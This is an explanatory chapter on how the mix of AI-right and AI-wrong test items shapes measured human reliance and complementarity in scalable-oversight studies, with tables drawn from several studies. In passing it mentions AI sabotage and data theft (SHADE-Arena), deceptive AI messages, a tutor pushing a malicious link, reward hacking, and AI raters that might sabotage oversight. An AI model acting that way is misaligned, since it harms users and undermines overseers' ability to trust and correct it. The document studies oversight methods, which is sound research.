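<!-- Editor's note, not for print: Phang et al. (2021) and newer tests of model-filtered items are left out, because no page on them was supplied; the table on filtering against Sonnet or Gemini is worked out from Shi et al. instead. How QuALITY's hard subset was selected is taken from the brief and should be checked against the QuALITY paper. The explanation of weights is textbook material without a source. -->

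## How the mix of right and wrong AI answers shapes measured reliance

When a team chooses test questions, it also determines how often the AI will be right on them. In a study where people see AI output before they answer, that share can determine whether the AI seems to help. If the AI is right nearly every time, people can score very well by copying it, so if their accuracy rises with the AI's help, they may simply have copied its answers.

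### Two participants with the same score

Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. One participant copies all its answers and scores 90. Another checks them and also scores 90, getting 83 of the 90 questions the AI got right and 7 of the 10 it got wrong. The checker is far more useful as a supervisor, but the scores don't show this. If the AI had been right on only 60 questions and both participants had worked in the same way, the copier would have scored 60 and the checker about 83.

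Researchers can tell the two apart by reporting a pair of figures, for which Shi and colleagues use these symbols:

- *q₁*: people's accuracy on the items that the AI got right
- *q₀*: people's accuracy on the items that the AI got wrong

The copier has a q₁ of 100% and a q₀ of 0%, while the checker has a q₁ of 92% and a q₀ of 70%. Both figures are needed because a high q₁ can come from blind copying, and a high q₀ can come from rejecting whatever the AI proposes. On questions with two options, someone who always rejects the AI's answer would get every AI-wrong item right and every AI-right item wrong.

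Questions that the AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too, so a low q₀ does not prove that people copied the AI's answers. On the low-confidence test items in the study by Xu and colleagues, participants without help got 43.5% right where the AI was right and 19.3% where it was wrong. Researchers therefore also need to measure how accurate people are without assistance, both where the AI is right and where it is wrong. If q₀ is lower with assistance than without it, people are probably over-relying on the AI.

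Wrong labels affect q₀ more than q₁, because they make up a larger share of the AI's apparent errors than of its apparent correct answers. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of two-option items, and 5% of the labels are wrong at random. The AI will seem wrong on 14% of the items, but it was right on about a third of those. People who agreed with it on those items will seem to have copied a mistake. Shi and colleagues found a likely case in SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage transcripts. Participants had seemingly trusted a wrong verdict of "suspicious", but the transcript did contain the data theft that the model had described.

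### The same behaviour, with opposite results

Suppose that people working alone get 70% right, both on items that the AI gets right and on items that it gets wrong. When they see the AI's answer, they get 85% right if it is correct and 40% right if it is not. With p as the AI's accuracy, their overall accuracy is

accuracy with the AI = p · q₁ + (1 − p) · q₀

The table applies this to two sets of items, one on which the AI is right 60% of the time and one on which it is right 90% of the time:

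| | AI right on 60% | AI right on 90% |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, % correct | 70 | 70 |
| People with the AI, % correct | 67 | 80.5 |
| Apparent benefit of assistance, points | −3 | +10.5 |
| AI alone, % correct | 60 | 90 |
| People with the AI, compared with the AI alone, points | +7 | −9.5 |

One team would report that assistance made people worse, and the other that it made them much better, although people treated the AI's answers the same way in both. Assistance improves on people working alone only when the AI is right on more than two thirds of the items. The comparison with the AI alone runs the other way, so a team could also make the combination look good by choosing items that the AI often gets wrong. Neither set shows complementarity, because in each one either the people or the AI would do better alone than the two do together.

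Real people would probably behave differently with the two AIs. If they noticed that the AI was wrong 40% of the time, they might trust it less. But participants in these studies often don't find out which answers were right, so they may have little basis for adjusting their trust.

A very accurate AI also makes q₀ hard to measure. At 90% accuracy, a set of 100 items contains only 10 AI errors, and one unusually easy item among them can move q₀ by several points.

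### Two candidate answers from GPT-5-mini

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of showing people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the 122 low-confidence items. The model had answered 46 of these items correctly and 76 incorrectly.

| | AI right (46 items), % | AI wrong (76 items), % | All 122 items, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals alone | 43.5 | 19.3 | 28.4 |
| Individuals with two candidate answers | 60.9 | 24.6 | 38.3 |
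| Gain, points | 17.4 | 5.3 | 9.9 |

The gain in accuracy was statistically significant on items the AI answered correctly (p = 0.006) but not on items it answered incorrectly (p = 0.213). Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as over-reliance. However, accuracy did not fall on the items the AI got wrong, which weakens the evidence for that interpretation. Finding one significant gain and one non-significant gain also doesn't establish that the two gains differ. Based on the published intervals, the 12-point difference between the gains has a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +26.

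Other data suggest that many participants did defer. When the model's answer was wrong, 61% of responses adopted its suggestion, and 22.0% of those were correct, compared with 28.9% of the responses that rejected it. Some adopted suggestions could be correct because participants saw two candidate answers, and the second was sometimes right. Xu and colleagues also read the items and found that the candidates helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving people something specific to look for in a long story. On tedious questions, people seemed to use a wrong suggestion as a shortcut.

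The benefit of assistance nearly disappears when committees replace individuals. Unassisted committees got 35.2% right and assisted ones 38.5%, a gain of only four items out of 122, which could easily be due to chance. Voting added 6.8 points to the unassisted score but only 0.2 to the assisted one, probably because people who have read the same two suggestions tend to make the same mistakes, which a vote cannot remove. A study that reported only individual scores would therefore overstate the value of this assistance to anyone who could assign three people to each item.

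Xu and colleagues also tried *subtask delegation*. GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, left the rest to a participant, and combined everything into a final answer. On the 16 items from QuALITY, the test with long stories, this raised the score from 37.5% to 62.5%. But almost all of this "assisted" score was the AI's work, since the model answered 99.5% of the QuALITY subtasks itself and also scored 62.5% on those 16 items on its own.

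The same method got none of the 17 deception items right, although unassisted committees had got nine right. Copying did not cause these failures. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, none of which involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

### Fewer corrections in a larger study

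Shi and colleagues adapted both methods. In one, participants saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in random order, without the model's confidence. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash divided the task into subtasks and explained how each one related to the overall question. The table covers all 3,957 items and gives committee scores:

| | AI right, % | AI wrong, % | All items, % |
|---|---|---|---|
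| Compared with Sonnet: people alone | 76 | 36.7 | 62.5 |
| Compared with Sonnet: with its candidate answers | 84 | 20.6 | 61.7 |
| Compared with Gemini: people alone | 78 | 36.2 | 62.5 |
| Compared with Gemini: with its subtasks | 89 | 21.8 | 64.5 |

Sonnet's candidates slightly lowered overall accuracy and Gemini's subtasks slightly raised it, but in both cases people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. Unassisted committees were right on about 500 of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with about 280 for committees given its candidates. An oracle choosing between Sonnet and the committees would have scored 78.0% with unassisted committees and only about 72% with assisted ones.

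The mix of items determined whether the model's candidate answers raised or lowered people's overall accuracy. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, and its candidate answers lowered people's accuracy by 0.8 points. If people had responded in the same way to a model that was right on 90%, their accuracy would have risen by about 5 points.

These figures do not prove that assistance caused the change. Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies, and their records do not establish that they assigned people at random. On SafeAgentBench, the household-robot dataset, they had 11 unassisted participants, 21 who saw candidate answers and 43 who worked with subtasks. But the assisted groups did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, as one would expect if the AI had influenced them. If they had merely been less able, they should have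 done worse on both kinds of item.

Participants could follow the model's preferred answer without knowing which one it was. On Liar's Bench, where they judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, Sonnet sometimes preferred the wrong answer when the other candidate was right. In those cases, only 11% of the responses that picked one of the candidates picked the right one. The figure was 16% on Attune, where participants chose between two replies. Sonnet's explanations may have made its preferred answer more convincing.

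In one Liar's Bench item, a trading agent tells its manager about an insider tip, and the gold label is "not deceptive". All three unassisted participants gave that answer, while all three who saw Sonnet's candidate answers called the message deceptive. Those who saw Sonnet's answers were less confident on average than the unassisted participants, so they apparently had doubts but deferred to Sonnet anyway.

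Gemini's subtasks could mislead people even when its final answer was right. One question asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini answered correctly, but the three participants saw only its subtasks, some with answers filled in. Each participant started from a different subtask and arrived at a different wrong director.

The split also has a weakness, because Shi and colleagues sorted items by whether the model's separate benchmark answer was right, not by whether the advice on the screen was right. This matters most on FACTS Search, because the models had no web search when they assisted people. With Sonnet's candidates, committee accuracy there fell by 26.3 points. Some of those questions count as AI-right although participants probably saw wrong suggestions.

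Committees also made fewer corrections on unsafe requests. On SafeAgentBench's detailed unsafe plans, they were right 89.7% of the time alone, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. They became more accurate on the safe plans.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of assistance and found one that avoided this trade-off. It showed people the AI fact-checker's search results and quotations but not its reasoning or verdict. Each form went to a separate group, and all the groups came from one pool and worked during the same period, so the comparison is better controlled than the one by Shi and colleagues.

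The next table gives individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences, of which the fact-checker judged 60.5% correctly. The last column shows what individual accuracy would have been if the fact-checker had judged 90% correctly and people had responded in the same way.

| What participants saw | AI right, % | AI wrong, % | All 280 sentences, % | If the AI were right on 90%, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
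| Nothing from the AI | 71.3 | 61.5 | 67.3 | 70 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3 | 64.0 | 73.3 | 78 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86 | about 45 | 69.8 | 82 |

Quotations without a verdict helped people on sentences the AI got right and did no detectable harm on those it got wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but did serious harm when it was wrong. (The 45% figure can be calculated from the other two in its row.) The interface warned participants that the verdict could be incorrect, but this did not prevent the harm.

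Which method looks better depends on the AI's accuracy. Evidence alone gave the higher score on these 280 sentences, but the full output would have done so if the AI had been right more than about 74% of the time. The AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, so a team that tested both methods on a representative sample might have chosen the full output, which made people worse at catching errors.

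Evidence did no harm in the AI-wrong column, possibly because people in the evidence group never saw the wrong verdict. A fact-checker can draw the wrong conclusion from a good source, and a careful reader may still reach the right answer from the quotation. Two other forms of assistance, search results alone and a debate between two AI outputs, also left accuracy on AI-wrong sentences about the same. They did not help on AI-right sentences either, so participants may have ignored them.

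In the later round, participants were more practised and evidence no longer helped them. Showing them the full output with a confidence score significantly lowered accuracy. When people already get most sentences right, correct verdicts can fix few errors, and wrong verdicts have more chances to mislead them.

### Six right answers and four wrong ones

Some researchers set the AI's accuracy in advance. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared ways of presenting an AI's answers in three experiments with university students, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. For two of the experiments, they checked the models' answers to candidate questions and chose six that the AI had answered correctly and four that it had answered incorrectly, without altering any answers.

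One of these experiments used logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, with answers from ChatGPT-5. Each form of support had 20 participants:

| What participants saw | AI right, % | AI wrong, % | All ten questions, % | If the AI were right on 90%, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 | 59 |
| AI answer and probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 | 53 |
| AI answer and expert explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 | 65 |
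| AI answer and AI explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 | 85 |

People scored highest with AI explanations both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so explanations would rank first at any AI accuracy. But their 12.5-point lead over the AI alone depends on the AI being right on only 60% of questions. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, the lead would disappear once the AI was right on about 81% of questions, and at 90% people would score 5 points below the AI.

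The AI was wrong on four of the ten questions, so each group had 80 chances to correct it, compared with 20 if it had been wrong on only one. The AI was equally accurate for every group, so no group did better merely because its AI made fewer mistakes.

The drawback is that the set no longer represents the model's usual performance. The other fixed-accuracy experiment used puzzles in which people find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. DCNet, one of the two models that supplied answers, normally gets 87.9% of such puzzles right. Raising its error rate from 12% to 40% meant choosing many puzzles that are unusually hard for it, and people may respond differently to its mistakes on those puzzles than to its typical mistakes.

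Cohen and colleagues also had to choose the puzzles separately for each form of support, because the models fail on different ones. Differences between the groups could therefore come from the puzzles. People who saw AI explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors and those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%, but the overall differences in correction rates were not quite significant (p = 0.055). Each set contained only four AI errors, so one easy puzzle could account for much of this gap.

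The LSAT experiment had no group working without AI. It can show that explanations led to more corrections than the answer alone, but not whether any group corrected more errors than it would have without AI.

In the remaining experiment, 27 students solved puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. Cohen and colleagues had told the students that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. But in the 206 cases where a student's first answer differed from the AI's, the AI was right only 52% of the time. Average accuracy is a poor guide to whom to trust in a disagreement, because disagreements exclude the cases in which both sides are right.

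### Comparing people with simple deference

Another way to deal with copying is to check whether people scored higher than they would have by accepting every AI answer, which would give them the AI's own score. This comparison needs no extra participants, but it is fair only if people can see the AI's answer to the full question. In ChatBench, users had to describe the problem to a chatbot themselves, so they often could not see that answer.

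| Study and form of assistance | People alone, % | People with AI, % | Deferring every time, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, conversation with a model | 55 | 71 | 75 |
| Xu and colleagues, two candidates, individuals | 28.4 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| Shi and colleagues, candidates from Sonnet, committees | 62.5 | 61.7 | 65.3 |
| Shi and colleagues, subtasks from Gemini, committees | 62.5 | 64.5 | 63.4 |
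| Jain and colleagues, evidence only, individuals | 67.3 | 73.3 | 60.5 |
| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles with probabilities | 24.6 | 60.5 | 60 |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT with AI explanations | not measured | 72.5 | 60 |

In the puzzle experiment, people gained 36 points from the AI's help but scored almost the same as the AI alone. In only two rows of the table did people clearly do better than they would have by always accepting the AI's answer, and both of those studies used items that the AI often got wrong. In the study by Jain and colleagues, people already outscored the AI on those sentences before receiving any help.

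People who score below the AI can still be useful supervisors. Suppose that the AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and that participants behave like the LSAT group with AI explanations. They would reject about 10 of the AI's right answers and correct about 5 of its 10 wrong ones, so they would score about 85. An expert who reviewed only the answers they disagreed with would find at least half of the AI's mistakes. If they copied every answer instead, they would score 90, but the expert would have no disagreements to review.

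<!-- Editor's note, not for print: the contrast that Riedl and Weidmann draw between conversation and one-way advice on AI-wrong items is left out, because no page on it was supplied. The Recchia et al. figures are those already given in the first section; any further results from their deference test should be added from the paper. -->

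## Should the AI be ahead, level or behind?

Researchers usually decide which side should be ahead before they collect answers. Xu and colleagues wanted questions that the AI answered much better than lay people. Other teams have picked questions on which the two score about equally, or questions that people can answer but that are hard for AI. A team can also take questions from real use and accept whatever gap it finds.

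### The argument for an AI that is ahead

The case for giving the AI a lead, which also underlies sandwiching, has three premises:

1. People who oversee future AI systems will know less than those systems do.
2. Lay people working with today's models are in a similar position.
3. Methods that help lay people now will therefore help future overseers.

The prediction about future overseers assumes that people will still oversee AI. If AI raters come to judge better than people, developers could leave the judging to them. Jain and colleagues give several reasons to keep people involved. AI abilities are uneven, so people may still catch some errors, and a model that has learned to fool AI raters may not fool people. AI raters could also sabotage the process, and we have far more experience of deciding which people to trust than which AIs. Human values also change, and an AI is unlikely to work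 out what people want in a completely new situation without asking them.

Questions about human preferences partly weaken the case for requiring the AI to be ahead. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI on these questions. If human oversight lasts longest on them, requiring the AI to be ahead excludes some of the most relevant questions. But people are authorities only on their own preferences. On Attune, where participants had to guess which reply someone else had preferred, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than the committees.

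The claim that today's lay people resemble future overseers is harder to defend. A lay person who can't answer the warfarin question can find the answer in a reference book. If an AI tells a pharmacologist that two drugs interact through a mechanism nobody has described, the pharmacologist can't look that up, but can judge whether the mechanism is plausible and design an experiment to test it. The lay person has more outside help but is less able to judge the answer unaided. These differences affect the results in opposite directions, and it is unclear which has the larger effect.

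Much of the AI's lead over lay people comes from facts that other people wrote down, whereas a superhuman system might be ahead because it can follow chains of reasoning that no expert could. This difference could change which methods work. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, debate helped judges who lacked access to a text, but had mixed results when judges and debaters had the same information.

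A defender of these studies can reply that both supervisors face the same basic problem of whether to accept an answer they could not have produced. Researchers can also make the two situations more alike by banning searches and by choosing tasks where the AI's lead comes from reasoning, such as the BIG-Bench logic puzzles, where it was 32 points ahead.

That reply is less convincing because expertise can change how people respond to help. In the study by Jain and colleagues, a few hours of practice seem to have been enough for the AI's evidence to stop helping people. Experts have years of training, so they may respond differently again.

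Even if the two situations are alike, a method could stop working as the gap grows. For example, quotations from sources help people catch a fact-checker's mistake only if people can understand them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not establish how complementarity will behave with superhuman systems. They conclude more narrowly that assistance must make errors easier to detect and must preserve the corrections people would have made without it. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target" and want a repeatable process for developing methods, because any one method may stop working.

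Failures with a narrow gap between the AI and people probably carry over to wider gaps better than successes do. If people copy the mistakes of a model that is barely ahead of them, there is little reason to expect them to catch those of a much stronger one. To check on a small scale whether the method still helps as the gap widens, researchers can give similar people the same questions with increasingly capable models.

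The argument is a good reason to include questions on which the AI is ahead in tests of oversight methods. It is a weaker reason to require a large lead throughout a set meant to measure complementarity, because a large lead usually leaves people fewer AI mistakes to correct.

### What each kind of gap can test

| Who is ahead | What a study can find out | What it will struggle to find out |
|---|---|---|
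| AI | Whether people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do | Whether people add anything to the AI's accuracy |
| Neither | Whether people and AI can beat both partners under favourable conditions | How often such conditions occur |
| People | What people can do that AI cannot yet do | Whether people can judge answers they could not produce |
| Whichever side real use favours | Whether adding people would improve this work today | Whether the result will hold for a different model or task |

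### Choosing questions to make the two sides level

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran the experiment on reviews and law-school questions that Riedl and Weidmann later re-analysed. They wanted level partners because of a pattern in earlier research on AI explanations. Explanations had improved people's decisions, but in all eight results that they list, the AI alone did better still. The table shows three of these, with their own result for beer reviews in the last row:

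| Task | People alone, % correct | AI alone, % correct | People with AI, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1 | 87.0 | 74.6 |
| Predicting income category | 65 | 75 | 73 |
| Predicting nutrition | 46 | 75 | 74 |
| Judging whether beer reviews are positive | 82 | 84 | 89 |

Bansal and colleagues suspected that the AI's large lead had left people few mistakes to correct and had encouraged them to trust it. They therefore ran pilots first to measure people's accuracy, which was 87% on beer reviews and 85% on book reviews. They picked 50 unambiguous reviews of each kind so that their AI, a small language model called RoBERTa, got 84% right. On 20 LSAT questions from a preparation book, the AI scored 65% and pilot participants 67%. For the reviews, they also paid a bonus to anyone who scored above 90%, which nobody could earn by copying the AI.

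Every group that worked with the AI achieved complementarity, but explanations did not significantly improve on showing only the AI's answer and confidence. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. This may be why explanations looked so useful in earlier studies. When the AI is much more accurate than people are, making them agree with it more often raises their scores.

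Bansal and colleagues also reasoned that if explanations add nothing when people and the AI perform equally well, they are even less likely to produce complementarity when one performs better. That seems right, but the reasoning does not apply to improvement over people alone, because a persuasive explanation from a strong AI can raise people's scores by getting them to copy the AI's answers.

Making people and the AI exactly level proved difficult. Participants in the main study got 82% of the beer reviews right without help, five points less than in the pilot, which moved the AI from three points behind to two points ahead. Similar average scores also didn't ensure that people and the AI made different mistakes. Few book reviews were both hard for people and judged correctly by the AI. Seeing the AI's answer and confidence raised people's accuracy on them by only 2.2% of its original value,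 compared with 20.1% on the LSAT. Because the team chose the reviews to reach a target score, the results don't show how well people and AI would do on unselected reviews.

Researchers could also build a level set by mixing questions that favour people with questions that favour AI. *Do great minds think alike?* (Gor, Daumé and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 300,000 answers that 155 people and about 70 AI systems gave to quiz questions. People did better on questions that required conceptual reasoning or working out the best explanation from what they knew. Models such as GPT-4 Turbo did better at retrieving specific facts. On a mix of these questions, people and AI could score the same on average and still have plenty of each other's mistakes to correct. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, so people may no longer be ahead on the same kinds of question.

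### Puzzles that people can solve and AI cannot

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which the AI researcher François Chollet devised, take the opposite approach. They consist of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge but that were hard for AI models when each version came out. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the series, describes its goal in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as measuring the remaining gap between current AI and a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

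The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for puzzle-solving ability, and reports that people can solve all the games. ARC Prize also counts how many actions a player needs. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it, so it leaves out anyone who failed.

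ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was originally stricter, set at the performance of the second-best person. But in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the minimum number of actions impossible to achieve, however well someone played afterwards. A stricter baseline makes it harder for AI to pull ahead, so even here the gap depends on which people the AI is compared with.

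A set like this can identify work that people should keep doing themselves. It is less useful for studying oversight, because the participants play the games and never judge an AI's attempt. Someone who can solve a game might still miss a mistake in a long record of a model playing it.

### Accepting the gap that real use produces

Jain and colleagues took this approach with Gemini's replies. They did not require the AI to be ahead, so its 7-point lead over the human vote was a finding about this kind of fact-checking.

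This makes the result directly relevant to a developer who checks similar replies, but much of the human effort goes to items where it adds little, such as the 85% of sentences on which the AI was confident and well ahead of people. The sample also becomes outdated, because a newer Gemini would write different sentences and make different mistakes, so both the task and the AI's ability to do it would change.

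### When the AI has almost no mistakes left

A study of complementarity needs room to improve on the better partner's score, and a clear AI advantage does not guarantee it. On SimpleQA Verified, which Xu and colleagues left out of their hybridisation experiments, the AI led by 98.3% to 81.7%, so even a perfect selector could have added no more than 1.7 points to the AI's score. By the formula for paired tests given earlier, reliably detecting that gain would take around 600 questions, and detecting the smaller gain of a realistic selector would take far more.

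The same questions leave more room for improvement in a study that only compares people with and without assistance, because people's scores could rise by up to 18 points. But people could get most of that gain by copying the AI, so a rise would not show that they had learned to check its answers.

This lack of headroom, called *saturation*, was also the most common reason Shi and colleagues rejected datasets. A model scored 96% on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset about models that exploit flaws in how they are graded. Scores were between 82% and 98% on OS-Harm, which covers harmful behaviour by AI agents that operate a computer, when the task was a choice between two answers.

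Tasks on which AI rarely makes mistakes are close to what overseers of AI do. It makes sense to leave them out of research on complementarity, but this limits how widely the results apply. A developer who took the final suite as typical of oversight work would probably overestimate how often people can correct an AI.

### How new models change a fixed set of questions

A question set's headroom and the gap between AI and people can both change within months. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people were far ahead, and The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% through ARC Prize's standard interface and 99.9% through another interface that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. With the second interface, it was ahead of people, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of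 levels.

ARC Prize had expected the efficiency gap between people and AI to remain even after models could finish the games. But once a frontier model had worked out a game's rules, it generally played about as efficiently as people. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the more helpful interface. Meanwhile, the winning score in the yearly competition on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, had risen from 24.03% to 91.25%.

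Some of the original gap between people and AI on ARC-AGI-3 came from the test conditions. The two settings described in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) let GPT-5.6 retain its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. On one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings. A team using the leaderboard to find tasks where people outperform AI would have picked this game partly because of how the models were set up.

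A question set on which the AI is already ahead ages differently. Suppose that a new model keeps all of GPT-5-mini's correct answers on the questions of Xu and colleagues and corrects a random half of its mistakes, while the committees' answers stay the same:

| | GPT-5-mini | Model with half as many mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| AI, % correct | 68.9 | 84 |
| Committee, % correct | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| AI advantage, points | 19 | 35 |
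| Only the people right (Ω), % | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| Only the AI right (R), % | 27.9 | 39 |
| Risk items for each opportunity item | 3.1 | 8.8 |

The set would better meet the requirement for an AI advantage, but people could correct only half as many mistakes, and those mistakes would be much harder for a selector to pick out. In reality, the problem would probably be worse, because a better model can correct its own errors but not a wrong gold label. Mislabelled questions would therefore make up a growing share of the items on which people seemed to be right and the AI wrong.

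### A weaker model, harder questions or a new selection

The cheapest response is to keep the questions and use a weaker model, because a team can reuse its labels and human answers. It can also compare its results with earlier ones and, if it stores a copy of an open model, run the same AI for years. But the weaker model may make different mistakes from the systems people use, or mistakes that are easier to spot. Weakening a strong model by taking away its search engine or memory has a similar drawback, because people would then be correcting mistakes caused by the restriction.

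Finding a model of the right strength can also be difficult. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, was far too weak for FACTS Search. But an AI can be strong even on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open Qwen model that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 while running on four graphics processors without internet access.

Harder questions let researchers keep studying the strongest models. For example, Xu and colleagues found 13.3 points of headroom above GPT-5-mini on FACTS Search, compared with 1.7 on SimpleQA. ARC Prize replaces its whole benchmark as AI improves, and is already considering what the next one should test.

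Each replacement requires new human data. ARC Prize paid participants $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Paying 500 people for one session each would cost $57,500 before bonuses. If the new questions test harder knowledge, lay people may be unable to answer any of them. ARC-AGI avoids this by testing its puzzles on the public. Jain and colleagues expect expert labels to become harder to collect as AI improves, and suspect that there is already no good way to get them for some subjects, such as moral reasoning.

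The third option is to keep a large pool of questions and select from it again whenever a better model appears. For example, a team could keep only the datasets on which the latest model scores below 70%. This preserves headroom but hides progress. If the AI is wrong on more than 30% of the selected questions every year, complementarity may look equally promising every year, even as those questions represent less and less of the work. Each new selection also tends to include more mislabelled questions and puts the model used for screening at a disadvantage.

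A team can reduce this problem by reporting what share of the question pool qualified each time. If 60% of the candidates had enough headroom one year and 10% the next, readers would know that the opportunity for people had shrunk, even if scores on the selected questions had not changed. The team could also set aside a small random sample of the original pool and test every new model on it, to see how the gap changes on a fixed set of questions.
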